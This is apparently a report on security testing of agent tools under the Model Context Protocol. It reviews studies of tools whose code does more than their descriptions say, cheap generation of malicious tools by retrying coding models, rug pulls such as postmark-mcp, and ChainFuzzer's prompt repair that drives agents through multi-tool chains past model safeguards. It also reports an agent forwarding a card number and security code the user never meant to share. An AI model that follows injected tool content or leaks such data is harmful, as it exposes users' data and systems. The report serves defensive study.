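The DCIChecker study tested whether four existing security scanners could detect the artificial mismatches and the 197 real ones. Agent Scan and MCP-Shield look for signs of attack in agent tools, while Semgrep and Bandit search ordinary source code for risky patterns. The researchers also tested MCPDiFF, the program Li and colleagues developed for their February study, but had to rebuild it from the published description because they had no version they could run in their setting.

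| Program | Artificial function mismatches found (of 160) | Artificial side-effect mismatches found (of 120) | Real mismatches found (of 197) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 144 | 119 | 192 |
| MCPDiFF (rebuilt) | 46 | 66 | 90 |
| Agent Scan | 43 | 26 | 50 |
| Bandit | 17 | 41 | 34 |
| MCP-Shield | 5 | 3 | 21 |
| Semgrep | 2 | 10 | 5 |

The comparison favours DCIChecker. Its output determined which real tools entered the sample, and its categories shaped the artificial ones. The other programs also serve different purposes. Bandit flagged 31 of the 40 artificial data leaks, probably because sending data over a network often involves code that it classifies as risky. It doesn't compare the code with the description, so it can't distinguish a file-sharing tool that is supposed to upload files from a PDF converter that isn't. The table also counts only detections, so a scanner that flagged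 every tool would get a perfect score.

None of the four scanners flagged more than about a quarter of the real mismatches, so a clean report from one of them is weak evidence that a tool does only what its description covers.

### MCPDiFF and the 13% figure

Li and colleagues measured whole servers instead of individual tools. MCPDiFF maps which functions in a server's code call which others. It follows the calls from every function that no other function calls, and a language model summarises what each chain of calls does. A language model also extracts the features listed in the server's documentation, such as the README (a project's introductory page). MCPDiFF then converts the summaries and the documented features into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and checks how well they match.

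| Match level | Agreement between documents and code | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Rare | Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The often-quoted figure of about 13% combines the servers with partial and rare matches, 1,393 of 10,240. The corrected estimate for DCIChecker happens to be close, but it is a share of tools, not servers. MCPDiFF and DCIChecker also use different thresholds. If a server has twenty features and one is an undocumented command that deletes accounts, 95% of its features match its documentation. MCPDiFF would class that server as mostly matching, outside the 13%. DCIChecker counts a server as affected if a single tool has a mismatch, and by that measure 35% of servers were affected.

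An agent sees the tool descriptions that a server sends it, but it doesn't normally see the README. If a function is missing from the README but has an accurate tool description, MCPDiFF can report a mismatch even though the agent and a tester with the tool list can both see the function. MCPDiFF can also report no mismatch when the README explains a side effect that the tool description omits.

Li and colleagues single out three servers whose descriptions do not match their code. The documentation of longport-mcp, a server for a financial trading platform, omits functions that submit and cancel orders. The documentation of zerops-mcp describes it as a read-only connection to the code-hosting site GitHub, but its code includes a function, updateUser, that changes user information. And mcpx-py, a toolkit for building MCP software, has an undocumented function, killtree, that can shut down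 any process on the computer along with every process it started.

All three functions could do serious damage if an attacker reached them, but Li and colleagues don't report whether the servers offer them to agents as tools. A function that no other function calls may be a tool, but it may also be leftover code or a helper meant for other programmers. The latter is quite possible for killtree, which is part of a development toolkit. Vaughan describes the trading functions as missing from longport-mcp's tool descriptions, but Li and colleagues refer only to its documentation. If the tool list does include submit_order, the gap affects people who relied on the README more than a security test based on the list.

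MCPDiFF's accuracy is also uncertain. Li and colleagues don't report checking a sample of its results by hand, and the rebuilt version found fewer than half of the real mismatches in the DCIChecker study, partly because MCPDiFF ignores overclaims. But it also caught only 20 of the 40 artificial examples of undeclared functions, which it is designed to find.

The February study is more useful for comparing groups of servers because of its size. At the marketplace MCPMarket, 22.3% of servers were partial or rare matches, compared with 13.6% at Smithery and 11.3% at MCP World. Popularity did not reliably indicate a good match. Among servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), 53.5% matched their documents fully, compared with 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. This may be because popular servers have more features to document. The worst mismatches became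 rarer as popularity increased, from 3.5% of the least popular servers to none of the 19 with at least 10,000 stars.

### Malicious code behind a harmless description

An attacker can also create a mismatch on purpose, by publishing a tool that looks useful and waiting for someone to install it. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how easily a language model can write the code for such a tool. When the agent picks the tool for a task, the code runs with the agent's access to files, so it can reach stored passwords and the agent's memory of earlier work. The code doesn't automatically receive the user's request, but the model may pass parts of the request as arguments.

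The researchers chose 13 harmful behaviours. Some resemble ordinary malware, such as encrypting files or using up the computer's processing power. Others specifically target agents, such as planting false records in an agent's memory so that it gives wrong answers later.

The MalTool program asks a coding model for a tool with one of these behaviours and runs the result in a controlled environment with fake passwords, test databases and a stand-in for the attacker's server. It accepts the tool only if the harm occurs and the code differs enough from earlier examples. Otherwise, it tries again. Without retrying, a version of the Phi-4 model with weakened safety training produced working code for hijacking the processor in only 2% of attempts, but with retrying, MalTool obtained all 100 of the tools it needed for that behaviour.

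Hu and colleagues report similar success in generating malicious tools with models whose safety training was intact, including commercial ones. The average cost of a working malicious tool ranged from 1.3 cents with GPT-4o to 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. They produced 1,300 standalone tools, 100 for each behaviour. They also inserted harmful code into 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces. This code runs on every call while the advertised function continues to work. An attacker could therefore produce malicious tools cheaply, but the figures do not measure how many are in circulation.

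Like find_colleague, the altered tools would pass a conventional test because they still return the right answer. Hu and colleagues also tried detectors that inspect code, including VirusTotal (a commercial malware-detection service), Bandit, Semgrep and three scanners made for agent tools. The detectors missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

MalTool's own checks suggest a better way to test. To detect file theft, the program plants a file with known contents and checks whether those contents reach the stand-in server. It detects other harms by comparing files and databases before and after a call, or by measuring processor use. A security tester could do the same without reading any code. Unlike MalTool, however, the tester would not have been told which of the 13 behaviours to check for, so they would need to run every check and could still miss a harmful behaviour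 outside those 13.

Comparing descriptions with code should expose some of these tools, because their descriptions omit the harmful behaviour. But an attacker who expects the comparison could put the harmful code in an external library that DCIChecker doesn't open, or have the tool download it after installation. If the tool runs on the attacker's own server, there may be no source code to inspect. An attacker could also disclose the behaviour in bland terms. A description that includes "sends diagnostic data to improve the service" would be consistent with the code under the formal definition, whatever the developer does with the data. A consistent description is more useful for planning tests, but the tool may still be harmful.

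### Controls that do not rely on the description

Vaughan recommends that users of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, use its settings to list the tools the agent may call, require approval for risky ones, and set a time limit on each call. Vaughan treats the list as the main defence against undeclared functions. It would stop an agent from calling submit_order on longport-mcp if the user had left that tool off the list. But the undeclared functions that DCIChecker looks for are inside tools the agent has good reason to call, and a user who allows the PDF converter, for example, also allows its upload.

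Approval has the same weakness when the approver relies on the tool's description. A time limit helps only when the hidden behaviour is slow. Vaughan suggests that a 15-second limit would probably interrupt the upload of a large PDF, but a short contract could be uploaded in a second.

The DCIChecker paper's recommendations include running doubtful tools in isolation and restricting where they can send data. If a converter is supposed to work locally, a rule that blocks all its network connections would stop the upload even if nobody suspected it, and would alert a tester when the tool tried to connect. The rule wouldn't help with a tool that needs the internet for its normal work and sends private data to the same service.

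The researchers also want marketplaces to ask for evidence before publication that a server's descriptions match its code, and to show users the result. This could prevent many accidental mismatches, especially because so many come from a small number of servers. But the result would apply only to the version checked, and a developer can change a tool afterwards.

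## Tool descriptions that change after they have been checked

A check that a server's descriptions match its code is useful only until the publisher changes either one. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured how often publishers change the short descriptions they file with the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. The study followed 19,099 servers for 88.6 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Within 30 days, about 3% of descriptions changed, and about 12% of registry entries changed in at least one field, such as the version number.

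The registry caps this text at 100 characters, so it only briefly describes the server as a whole. The server sends its tool descriptions to the agent separately, and Bharti didn't observe them. The study therefore measures how long a check of the registry stays current, which is only a rough guide to how often the text a model reads changes.

### Detecting a change with a hash

Bharti's software checked the registry every four hours and saved a copy whenever something had changed, for a total of 120 copies. For each server in each copy, Bharti computed one SHA-256 hash of the whole entry and another of the description alone. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, which stays the same if the text is identical and changes if even a comma is different. Comparing hashes shows which entries changed but not whether the change matters, because a corrected typo and a new purpose both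 produce a new hash.

A server counted as changed if its hash differed from the starting value at any point in the period, even if the publisher later restored the old text.

| Period | Entries with any change | Entries with a changed description |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.87% | 3.32% |
| 60 days | 16.30% | 5.52% |
| 89 days | 19.11% | 6.85% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable, because three separate 30-day periods gave similar results for changes to any field (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%). The 89-day figures are based on nine heavily overlapping groups of servers from the start of the study.

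Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti observed often enough to compare, 75.2% never changed, and the 5% that changed most accounted for 61.2% of all changes. New servers changed especially often. Among those Bharti could follow from arrival through the tenth week, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that, among the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address over a period of up to eleven months. Those servers make up 21% of all 21,643 in the registry, which is close to Bharti's result. The paper says 40.6% of the 8,900 had changed "silently", but the word overstates the problem because the paper counts every rewritten description as a silent change. A more serious finding is that none of the registry's 72,606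 version records contains tool definitions, so nobody can tell from the registry when a publisher adds or rewrites a tool.

A stable entry doesn't show that the server is still running. Only 0.7% of Bharti's entries were missing at the end of the study. But Padilla (2026) contacted live servers on the internet in July 2026 for *Exposed by Design*, and 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later.

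### How long a verdict lasts

Suppose a scanner approves a server today, and the approval applies only while the registry entry stays the same. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If every entry had that same chance of changing each day, the chance of no change after t days would be

S(t) = (1 − 0.01465)^t

The table compares this formula with Bharti's measurements.

| Age of verdict | Formula | Measured, whole entry unchanged | Measured, description unchanged |
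|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 90.2% | at least 88.1% | at least 96.7% |
| 30 days | 64.2% | 88.1% | 96.7% |
| 90 days | 26.5% | 80.9% (at 89 days) | 93.2% (at 89 days) |

The measured values for seven days are lower limits, because an entry that lasted 30 days unchanged also lasted seven.

The formula fails because it treats each change as if it happened to a server that had not changed before. Suppose one server out of 100 changes every day and the other 99 never change. The daily rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 26% of the servers will have changed after 30 days, but only one has. More generally, if servers have different daily chances of changing, the average share that remains unchanged is at least as high as the formula predicts from the average chance, and the error grows with the differences between servers.

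The measured average can be misleading for a particular server. Among 3,492 older servers, 31.2% of those that had changed before 29 June changed again in the last month of the study, compared with 4.4% of the rest. A month-old verdict would therefore still match the entry about 69% of the time for the first group and 96% for the second. These figures can't be used to predict what an attacker will do, because an attacker can wait for the verdict and then change the entry.

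### Verdicts that were born stale

Bharti also runs a commercial scanner, mcpindex.ai, in which a language model judges registry descriptions. The scanner stores each verdict with a hash of the text it judged. In late July 2026, 747 of its 18,543 verdicts (4.03%) concerned text that the registry no longer published. In 368 of these cases, the publisher had changed the description after the scanner judged it. The other 379 (51%) were "born stale", meaning that the scanner had judged an old copy of text the registry had already replaced.

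So about 2% of all the verdicts were out of date from the start. The 51% comes from one scanner whose records Bharti hasn't released, so it may not hold for others. Expiry dates would have helped very little, because only 13 of the 747 stale verdicts had passed theirs. Bharti's scanner no longer issues verdicts based on a copy more than 24 hours old. A security tester who writes test cases from a tool list saved last month can make the same mistake.

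### Tool lists that change during use

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server's tool list can change in the middle of a job, and the server can notify subscribed clients with a notifications/tools/list_changed message. A client that receives it discards its stored list and requests a new one. In an example from the protocol's Python documentation, an agent calls a tool named enable_reports, which adds a second tool, sprint_report. A tester who reads the list before that call won't find sprint_report on it.

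A client without a subscription may use an outdated tool list until it expires, which takes five minutes in an example from Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026). Some clients may also ignore the message that the list has changed. In the forum post *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that its command-line version didn't fetch new tools until the user restarted the session.

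The same user wanted the feature so that a server could show one discovery tool at first and add the others when the agent needed them, leaving more room in the model's input. Codex CLI also finds tools by searching catalogues on the user's computer, in the workspace and on remote servers, according to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Registry Description Drift* (2026). The tools an agent gets this way depend on the task and on what the catalogues contain that day, so no single list covers them all.

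Software updates can change a tool without changing the list. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where a launcher downloads the software when the agent starts. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server at the security company Corelight whose settings specified one exact release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including one that handles encryption. The launcher kept the server's own version fixed but selected the supporting packages' versions again each time it rebuilt the installation.

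### Honest updates and rug pulls

Most changes are probably routine, such as a bug fix or a move to a new hosting company. But in a rug pull, a server behaves harmlessly until users approve it, then acts maliciously. In the classic version, the attacker replaces an approved tool description with one that contains malicious instructions, as in the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA describes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also counts it as a rug pull when the attacker changes the code or redirects the server's address but leaves the description alone.

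A legitimate update and a rug pull can look identical from outside. Kraishan found 370 servers that had kept the same registry name but moved their network address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were ordinary migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

One documented case is postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, though Postmark had no part in it. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer uploaded it to npm, a public software library, on 15 September 2025. Two days later the developer released a malicious version, 1.0.16, with one added line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. Koi, the security company that discovered the line, counted 15 earlier versions that worked properly. Koi presents the case as a betrayal of trust that can take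 months to build, but by The Hacker News's dates, all 15 versions were released within two days.

The public malware database OSV listed the package on 26 September. The developer deleted it from npm after Koi made contact, but that did not remove copies already installed. The package had been downloaded 1,643 times. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess based on how many downloads were in active use and how much email each organisation sent.

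Koi found no other change in version 1.0.16, so this was a rug pull in the code. A client that compared tool descriptions before and after the update would not have flagged it.

Rug pulls may also be a minority of attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 82% of the malicious MCP servers in a study by the security company Ox Security were already malicious in the first version Ox observed. For those servers, a careful first test matters more than a retest.

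### Pinning versions and hashes

Pinning a version tells the launcher to install only that release. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept out the malicious line. Corelight's experience shows, however, that pinning a server may still let its supporting packages change. Vaughan advises readers to pin servers with SHA-256 hashes, but the sample configuration contains only a version number, so it has this weakness.

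Corelight then froze all the packages on five servers. It installed each server once, from a file that listed a hash for every package, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and their packages never changed.

Frozen code also misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have downloaded that day. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a browser-control server that its maintainers archived in May 2025. It has a flaw that lets a prompt injection run any command on the user's machine, and the maintainers don't plan to fix it. A company that freezes its servers needs someone to look for new vulnerabilities, install the fixes and test the result.

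A client can also store a hash of each tool's definition when the user approves the tool, then check the current definition against it before later calls. The hash should cover the name and input format as well as the description, or the publisher could add a new input field unnoticed. It also has to ignore harmless formatting differences. In Bharti's scanner data, 34 of 781 apparent changes were spaces that the scanner had removed before hashing.

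### Renewed approval and scheduled retests

When a hash changes, the client can block the tool until somebody approves the new version. Kraishan recommends this for servers that move to a different host. At the rates in Bharti's study, a company with 50 servers would have to approve a changed registry description about once every ten days, but about five changed entries a week if a change to any field required approval. Most of those requests would be for routine updates from the same few servers, and people who approve routine requests all week may stop reading them. Showing the old and new text side by side would make each decision quicker.

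Companies can also retest on a schedule. Bharti found that concentrating on the servers that changed most in the past works poorly for descriptions. Rechecking the top 5% would have covered only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed. Few servers had any earlier description change to rank them by, and the ranking couldn't include servers that weren't listed yet. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, which would mean about 39 checks a day, and also rechecking the whole registry regularly. A full weekly pass would add about 2,700 checks a day, and a monthly one about 630.

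Nine days passed between the malicious release of postmark-mcp and its OSV listing. A weekly retest would have fallen within that period at least once, while a monthly one would have had about a 30% chance of doing so. To detect the attack, the retest would have needed to check the mail log for extra recipients, because the agent's record showed only that an email had been sent successfully.

### The same hash with different code

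Suppose the office assistant's find_colleague tool runs on an outside company's server. On Monday, a tester stores a hash of its name, description and input format. On Tuesday, the operator adds code that sends every query to an analytics company. The description still reads "Look up a colleague's team and phone number", so the hash doesn't change. The client doesn't ask for approval, and if only a new hash can trigger a retest, nobody retests the tool.

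For a tool installed on the company's own computer, a hash of the package would reveal the edit because the hash covers the code. With a remote server, the company has no code to hash. Ox Security found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, where outsiders couldn't verify the code. Bharti therefore warns that the 75% of servers with unchanging entries should still be tested.

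Testers can still call a remote tool regularly and compare its behaviour with earlier results. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) tested six agents against servers that worked correctly at first and then became malicious. Its monitoring program, SHIELD, reduced attacks that relied on deception, but when a server stopped doing its job, SHIELD could only detect the failure, not prevent it. Comparing results would also not expose the leak in find_colleague, which happens on the operator's machine. The company can limit the damage by giving the tool only the data it needs, which for a directory lookup is a name.

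## Vulnerabilities that appear only when tools are combined

An agent can do harm even when its tools match their descriptions and never change, because data can pass from one tool to the next. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searched for vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. It confirmed 365, of which 302 need more than one tool. Testing each tool on its own would miss those 302, although the exact count depends on several choices in the study.

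### A bug fix that runs a stranger's code

In the study's opening example, a user asks an agent to find a patch, a piece of code that corrects a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable given what the user wants, but if an attacker published the patch, the agent has run the attacker's code.

This can happen even if none of the four tools has a hidden function. A tester who tries the download tool alone sees it fetch a file, which does nothing until something runs it. A tester who gives the execution tool their own script sees the script run correctly. The danger arises when an agent downloads a file with one tool and runs it with the other, and none of the tool descriptions covers this combination.

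### Direct and indirect dependencies

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways one tool can depend on another. In a direct dependency, a later tool takes part of an earlier tool's output as its input. For example, the search tool returns a web address, and the model passes that address to the download tool. The model may alter the value slightly before passing it on.

In an indirect dependency, one tool stores data in a shared place and a later tool reads it from there. The shared place may be a file, a database record, a cache or an index that the agent searches. In the patch example, one tool writes the downloaded code to a file, and another receives only the file's location.

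Indirect dependencies are harder to see in a record of tool calls. The record of the last step might show a request to run fix.py without showing that the file's contents came from a stranger's website. The two steps can also be far apart in time. For example, the office assistant might use create_event to copy text from an outsider's email into a calendar entry. A week later, read_calendar would return that text as part of the user's own calendar. Static analysis (examining code without running it) can find some leaks through shared storage, and a later section describes one.

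### How ChainFuzzer finds a chain and gets an agent to follow it

ChainFuzzer works backwards from a sink, the point where data has a serious effect. Wu and colleagues listed Python functions that run system commands, run program code, send network requests, query databases or fill in page templates. A tool counts as a sink if its code calls one of these functions and the tool's input can influence what the function receives. For example, a tool that runs whatever command the model supplies qualifies, unlike one that always runs the same command. Of the 998 tools, 199 qualified.

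The program then looks for tools that could feed each sink. It links two tools directly if the output of one contains something the other accepts, such as a web address. It links them indirectly if one can write to a file or database and the other can read or run what is stored there. Some of the resulting chains fit together technically but make no sense as a job, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index. A language model removes those, leaving 2,388 candidate chains.

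The researchers examined every link by hand in ten chains from each application. They agreed with 714 of the 740 links, and 183 of the 200 chains were correct throughout. The chains averaged 3.7 links, so a typical one involved four or five tools. The check shows that most of the chains ChainFuzzer proposed were real, but it did not measure how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed. The language model may have removed some of those, because it kept only chains that an agent would plausibly follow for a realistic task, but an injected instruction could make an agent call tools in an order that no user would want.

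The next stage is to get the agent to follow a possible chain. A language model writes a first prompt with step-by-step instructions for using the tools in the planned order. The agent may still skip a step, choose a different tool or stop to ask for approval. ChainFuzzer records every call, and a language model compares the record with the plan, identifies what went wrong and makes a small change to the prompt. For example, if a step failed because a file didn't exist, the new prompt includes an instruction to create the file first. This continues until the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row or the budget runs out.

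In the last stage, ChainFuzzer feeds hostile input into the chain and tests whether the model's safeguards stop the effect. The input may come from the user or from outside content that the agent reads. For system commands, ChainFuzzer confirms a vulnerability once the hostile input influences what reaches the function that runs them. For the other kinds of sink, it also looks for evidence such as a network request to an internal address.

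### What ChainFuzzer found in 20 applications

The 20 applications each have at least 2,000 stars on GitHub, and Wu and colleagues ran all of them with GPT-5.1. Nineteen had at least one confirmed vulnerability.

| What the attacker could influence | Input from a malicious user | Input from outside content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system command | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| A network request | 44 | 53 | 97 |
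| Program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| A database query | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| A page template | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 225 | 140 | 365 |

Network requests are dangerous when an attacker can choose the address, because the agent's computer may be able to reach internal services that outsiders can't. They are also the only category in which outside content was the more common source. The researchers note that agents often take addresses from pages they have retrieved.

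The run took 68 hours on one desktop computer, or 3.4 hours per application. ChainFuzzer took an average of about 19 minutes to find the first vulnerability in an application, so a developer could reasonably run such a search before each major release.

The 302 multi-tool vulnerabilities outnumber the 63 single-tool ones by almost five to one, but the ratio depends on how one counts. All 365 end in one of the 199 sinks, so some sinks must have more than one vulnerability. Wu and colleagues don't define what makes two vulnerabilities distinct. If they count two chains into the same tool separately, the ratio partly reflects how many routes lead to each sink, and one repair to that tool could remove both vulnerabilities.

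"Confirmed" here means that a vulnerability passed ChainFuzzer's own checks. Wu and colleagues report no confirmation from the applications' developers. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, used a stricter standard that also considers existing protections, permissions and how people deploy the software. Cui reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviours in 13 code repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and protections were enough to rule out the other 20 under the conditions tested. This shows how often a dangerous-looking operation turns out to be guarded, but the rate doesn't carry over to ChainFuzzer. Cui's preprint covers a different set of behaviours, and ChainFuzzer ran its attacks, which would normally have excluded any that a protection blocked.

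### Why one prompt per tool is not enough

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of prompt repair on the same 200 sampled chains by running each chain's first prompt ten times, then its repaired prompt ten times.

| Measure | First prompt | Repaired prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent followed the whole chain | 27.05% | 95.45% |
| Chains that the agent followed in five runs out of five | 9.5% | 92.5% |

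The first prompts named the right tools in the right order, but the agent still did not follow the chain in almost three-quarters of runs. If a tester wrote one prompt for each tool, the agent would probably follow a given chain even less often. When such a test ends without harm, the agent may have resisted an attack, or it may never have reached the point where the attack could work. A tester can tell which happened only by checking the record of tool calls.

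Repeating the same prompt helps less than the 27% figure suggests. If every chain had a 27% chance of success in each run, ten runs would reach a given chain at least once about 96% of the time. But at that rate only about 0.1% of chains would succeed five times out of five, and 9.5% did. So a few chains must have been easy to reach with the first prompt, and many others much harder than average. To reach the harder chains, the tester has to find out why the agent left the path and rewrite the prompt.

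The two measures also explain an apparent mismatch in the study's totals. ChainFuzzer produced stable prompts for 2,213 of the 2,388 candidate chains, or 92.7%. That is the share of chains that passed the five-in-a-row test, while the study's 95.45% figure is a share of runs. In the sample, 92.5% of chains passed the test, close to the rate for the full set. Even if the stable prompts never failed, the prompts for the remaining 7.5% must have followed their chains in about 39% of runs to bring the overall figure up to 95.45%.

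Without prompt repair, ChainFuzzer confirmed 96 vulnerabilities instead of 365. Without the search for chains, it confirmed 63, but this result is less informative because 63 is the number of single-tool vulnerabilities, which one would expect to remain. When the researchers limited the last stage to its initial hostile inputs, the total was 132. The model's safeguards therefore kept a first attempt from exposing many vulnerabilities that were still present.

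### Whether a user's own instructions count as an attack

In 225 of the 365 cases, the hostile input came from the user. Wu and colleagues have in mind an agent that a company runs in the cloud, where a customer could use a chain of tools to run commands on the company's computers. That is clearly an attack, but it is much less clear that the same chain is an attack when the agent runs on the user's own laptop, because the user could type the same command without the agent.

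OpenClaw, the application with the most GitHub stars in the study, is designed for the second case. According to its documentation, each installation has one trusted operator, and the software isn't meant to separate hostile users who share it. The default settings let the agent run commands on the host computer without approval, which the OpenClaw project calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". A company that offered OpenClaw to the public as a shared service would have the problem Wu and colleagues describe, and would need to isolate its users from one another.

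Excluding every case with a malicious user leaves the 140 vulnerabilities that start from outside content. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of those need more than one tool, but at least 77 do, because only 63 vulnerabilities in the whole study involve a single tool. The main finding therefore still holds under this stricter definition of an attack, though fewer cases support it.

### Harm that the list of dangerous operations leaves out

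ChainFuzzer can find only chains that end in one of its listed functions. The list covers well-known routes to running code or reaching internal systems, but not sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment. When the office assistant leaks a confidential contract, ChainFuzzer would not count read_file or send_mail as a sink unless the tool's code used a listed function.

Cui argues that such lists help locate code worth examining but can't establish whether it is dangerous. Three tools may contain the same command-running function, but one passes the model's input straight to it, one first replaces the input with a fixed value, and one checks the input against a list of allowed commands. A simple search for the function would treat all three alike. In 67 open-source agent projects, Cui's program found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations. It traced an input to 41% of them and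 found signs of a possible protection in 13%. Agent frameworks can also wrap an operation in their own functions, so a search for familiar Python names may miss it.

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with ChainFuzzer, studies how combined tools can leak data without code execution or an attacker. In one example, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount from a transaction record. The file-reading tool returns the whole record, and the agent sends all of it, including the credit card number and security code. Both tools work correctly, but the auditor receives data that the user never meant to share.

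Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data as

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the first tool retrieved, and D_trans is what the agent sent on. D_int is what the user intended to share, and D_nec is what the receiving tool needs to do the job. In the example, the date and amount belong to D_int, so the card number and security code are left over.

AgentRaft maps the possible links between tools, writes prompts that drive an agent along them and compares the transmitted data with the user's request. In a test environment built from 6,675 real tools, 57.07% of the potential tool chains exposed too much data. This figure doesn't measure how often ordinary requests leak data, because the test data deliberately included extra details that the agent could pass on by mistake, and a panel of language models decided what was necessary. The study does support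 using planned prompts. Random search found less than 20% of the problems after 300 attempts, while AgentRaft found 69% within 50 prompts and about 99% within 150.

ChainFuzzer also needs the tools' source code, which a company usually lacks for remote tools. The study covers only open-source applications, so it provides no estimate for commercial agents, whose developers may have added protections or connected more powerful tools.

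### Checking a whole chain before it runs

Wu and colleagues recommend restrictions at the sink, which work regardless of which chain of tools leads there. A tool that runs commands can be limited to a few fixed commands with checked arguments, and a tool that sends network requests can be limited to approved hosts. The harness can also label data from outside and block it from reaching sensitive functions.

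Another approach is to check the combination of tools at the start of a session. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this. Each tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data may be, whether the data may leave the organisation and which parts of the network the tool may use. The program combines the policies by applying the strictest value for each setting. If a file reader handles data that must stay inside the organisation, the program rejects any chain that adds a tool for sending data out. It also tracks sensitive data while the agent works and ends the session if the next call would break the combined policy.

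Checking the tools two at a time would not be enough. Suppose three tools may run in different parts of a company's network:

- Z₁ = {A, B}
- Z₂ = {B, C}
- Z₃ = {A, C}

Every pair shares one part, but Z₁ ∩ Z₂ ∩ Z₃ is empty, so there is nowhere all three may run. Schneider and colleagues therefore combine the policies of the whole chain.

The drawback is the large number of rejections. With 16 sample policies, the strict default mode blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode, which lets tools handle data more sensitive than their rating covers, blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These are shares of all possible combinations, so they don't measure how much useful work would stop. A company would still have to find out which blocked combinations its employees need.

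The method also relies on accurate policies, which a tool's developer or a security team must write. If a policy described find_colleague as internal, the tool would be allowed to handle confidential data despite its hidden analytics traffic.

### Tools that hinder one another without an attacker

Tools can also work badly together when nobody is attacking. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) defines "tool-space interference" as what happens when reasonable tools or agents make the whole system less effective when combined. The agent may take more steps, cost more to run or fail at its task.

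The main example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents work together on a task. If a developer adds an MCP server for GitHub, the system can work with GitHub through the browser, the command line or the new server. Switching to another branch (a separate version of the project's code) in the browser doesn't switch branches on the command line. An agent that overlooks this could edit the wrong version.

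In *Tool-space Interference*, a talk on the study, Easterbrook and Payne explain why testing often misses such problems. The developers of a system like Magentic-One can test its original tools together and adjust any of them. With the Model Context Protocol, users can add tools later, in combinations that no developer has tried.

Microsoft Research launched and inspected 1,470 public MCP servers to see how common the conditions for interference are. A program listed each server's tools, and GPT-4.1 planned test calls for them. The researchers did not compare agents' performance with and without particular servers, so the survey measures likely causes of interference rather than how often it occurs. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, and newer models may cope better with long inputs.

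Clashing names were one likely cause. The survey found 775 tools with this problem, and 32 different servers had a tool called "search". When two tools have the same name, some agent software reports an error and some adds a prefix to tell them apart, but a prefix doesn't always solve the problem. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a test in which the coding tool Cursor added the server's name to each tool but still ran whichever tool came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other. With two tools called send_email, a message could therefore go through the wrong company's server. A tester who tried each server separately would see both work correctly.

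Long outputs can also cause problems, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Half of the tools successfully called in the survey returned 98 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of a word), but one returned an average of 557,766. Sixteen tools returned more than 128,000 tokens, the limit for GPT-4o. The limit applies to the whole conversation, so outputs that fit separately can exceed it together, as two results of 70,000 tokens each would.

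Tool descriptions also take up space in the model's context. Most servers in the survey had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. At the time, OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools and suggested using fewer than 20 for better accuracy. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the coding tools Cursor and Cline set a limit of 40. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) estimates that a GitHub server with 80 tools uses about 55,000 tokens before the agent does any work. It recommends starting with two tools, one to look up other tools and one to call them. With that setup, a tester also has to check whether the agent finds the right tool.

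An unmarked or unclear error from one tool can cause problems in the next. MCP servers can mark a result as an error, but many returned error messages without that mark. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of the 5,983 unmarked results (59%) as describing an error. The share may be lower in normal use, because the survey's calls often lacked the login details that a service required. One search tool returned only the words "error: job". An agent that mistakes such a message for data could save it to a file or send it to a colleague, and the record of tool calls would show no failure.

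## Capabilities added by the platform: ServiceNow and coding agents

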